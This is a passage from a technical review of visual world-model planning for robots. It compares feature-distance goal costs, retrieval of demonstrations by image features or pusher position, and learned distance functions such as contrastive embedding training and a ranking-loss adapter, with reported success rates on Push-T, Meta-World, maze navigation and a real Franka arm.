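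The search found actions whose results the model predicted too favourably. Typically, the planner's choice had a predicted cost of 0.32 and a real cost of 0.63. The known solution had a predicted cost of 0.58 and a real cost of zero. In one example, the model predicted that the chosen actions would open a door, but it stayed half open.

This result seems to conflict with that of Sakib and colleagues, whose planner solved none of its 72 object episodes on Meta-World, even with perfect predictions. The choice of goals probably explains the difference. Jia and colleagues placed every goal where a single plan could reach it, so a plan that moved the object correctly could also end with the arm in the pose shown in the goal image. When the goal is the final image of a longer task, the planner can match the arm's pose long before it can finish moving the object. Jia and colleagues' Meta-World result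 therefore supports feature distance for goals within one plan's reach, but provides little evidence about more distant goals.

The diagnosis also predicts when more search will help. DINO-WM's successes on Push-T rose from 62 to 70 with four times as many samples. On Meta-World, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. The contrast was less clear for JEPA-WM, whose successes rose from 68 to 70 on Push-T and from 27 to 34 on Meta-World.

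Prediction errors alone can turn one kind of failure into the other. When Jia and colleagues reduced the precision of the values in DINO-WM's prediction model to 6 bits each, the share of scoring failures on Push-T rose from 22 to 80 per cent, even though the tasks, features and distance formula stayed the same.

Where the models' predictions were poor, the robot did better without them. It solved 127 of 168 new Meta-World tasks by executing the average of the 30 most relevant demonstration pieces. Using a model to choose the best of the same 30 pieces, it solved 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM. But the averaging method selected those pieces using the hand's intended final position, and it solved only 13 tasks without that information, so it is not a general substitute for planning from a goal image.

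### Finding demonstrations by image or by position

Jia and colleagues also tested whether image features could be used to find useful demonstrations. On Push-T, they retrieved pieces of demonstrations whose first and last images resembled the current and goal images, and added them to the candidates at the end of the search. They compared this with retrieval by the pusher's position and velocity. A full success required the combined position error of the block and the pusher to be within 20 units on a canvas 512 units wide.

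| Candidates added | DINO-WM, full success | JEPA-WM, full success | DINO-WM, block in place | JEPA-WM, block in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62/96 | 68/96 | 79/96 | 80/96 |
| Retrieved by image features | 72/96 | 78/96 | 86/96 | 88/96 |
| Retrieved by pusher position | 78/96 | 82/96 | 86/96 | 88/96 |

The two methods placed the block equally often, so the difference in success came from the pusher. Retrieval by position solved 12 episodes that retrieval by image did not. In 8 of them, retrieval by image put the block in place but left a combined error of between 20.1 and 28.1 units, just over the limit.

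The features used for retrieval were coarser than those in the planning cost. To make the search manageable, the researchers averaged the 16 × 16 patches into a 4 × 4 grid and compressed the result further. From these compressed features, a linear formula could locate the pusher only to within about 17 to 20 units, nearly the whole tolerance. These features were precise enough to find a similar push, but often not one that also ended with the pusher in exactly the right place.

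### Learning the distance

If raw feature distance doesn't track progress, researchers can train it to do so. In *Manipulate by Seeing*, Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023) started from R3M, a network pretrained on videos from wearable cameras. They fine-tuned the whole network on demonstrations that people had recorded with a hand-held grabber and a camera, using 100 demonstrations for most tasks and 400 for picking and placing.

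Let $i_t$ be the embedding of the current image, $i_g$ that of the goal, and $F(i_t,a)$ the predicted embedding after action $a$. Training minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(F(i_t,a_t),\,i_g)}}{e^{\cos(F(i_t,a_t),\,i_g)}+\sum_j e^{\cos(F(i_t,\hat a_j),\,i_g)}} ,$$

where $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action, $\hat a_j$ are actions picked at random from the data, and cos is the cosine similarity. The loss falls when the demonstrator's next step leads closer to the goal in the embedding than the random steps do. If people always reach for the object before pushing it, reaching has to reduce the distance too, even though the object hasn't moved. The robot can then plan just one step at a time, by choosing the action with the smallest predicted distance.

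On a real Franka arm, with 20 trials per task, this worked in 85 per cent of pushes, 60 per cent of pick-and-place attempts, 55 per cent of door openings and 40 per cent of knob turns. Ordinary imitation learning from the same demonstrations reached 70, 30, 40 and 20 per cent. An offline reinforcement-learning method came within one trial of the learned distance on the door and knob tasks. In another test, where the object could go around either side of an obstacle, the learned distance succeeded in 95 per cent of trials. Imitation failed in all of them because it averaged the two routes and pushed straight ahead.

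The starting features also mattered. When Wang and colleagues started with a network trained to classify ordinary photographs, success at pushing fell to 40 per cent. They did not test pixel distance or the distance between unmodified R3M features, so the experiment doesn't show how much their training improved the distance itself.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos did keep the vision network frozen. They added a small network, called an adapter, that transforms the features just before the planner compares them. The prediction model still receives the original features. At first the adapter changes nothing, so the planner begins with the raw feature distance $c$. Training then uses pairs of images from successful runs, an earlier one $e$ and a later one $l$, and minimises

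$$\max\{0,\; m+c(l,g)-c(e,g)\},$$

where $g$ is the goal and $m$ a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the later image is closer to the goal by at least $m$.

Training the adapter requires successful runs, which are rare when the raw cost guides a ball that starts far from the goal. The researchers started the ball near each goal, where the raw cost works, trained the adapter on those runs, then moved the starting positions outwards in stages. Failed runs contributed too, because some of their images resembled points on successful routes.

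In the two-room environment, the adapter raised success from 27 to 49 of 50 trials, and from 4 to 22 of 23 when the wall blocked the straight line to the goal. In a U-shaped maze, success rose from 41 to 48 of 50. After the researchers moved the wall and doorway, the adapter put 77.1 per cent of pairs across the wall in the right order, compared with 48.5 per cent without it. For the two rooms alone, the method used 6,121 practice runs and a signal for when the ball had arrived. A scene with several objects has many more possible starting arrangements, so covering them this way could take many more runs.

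The improvement over DINO-WM that Chahe and colleagues found in navigation, partly from a similar ranking step, also appeared with DINOv3 features.

In manipulation, planning can fail even with a better cost if the predictions lack detail. Sakib and colleagues trained a network on frozen DINOv2 features to score the distance from the hand to the object before contact, and from the object to its goal afterwards. Using this cost and the simulator's predictions, the planner solved 68 per cent of the trials on the six object tasks where the original feature distance had failed. With a different learned cost, which estimated the time left to the goal, it solved none, because the arm's travel time still dominated that cost. When the learned prediction model replaced the simulator, the success rate with the first cost fell to nearly zero, because the predicted features were not detailed enough to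 show how the hand met the object.
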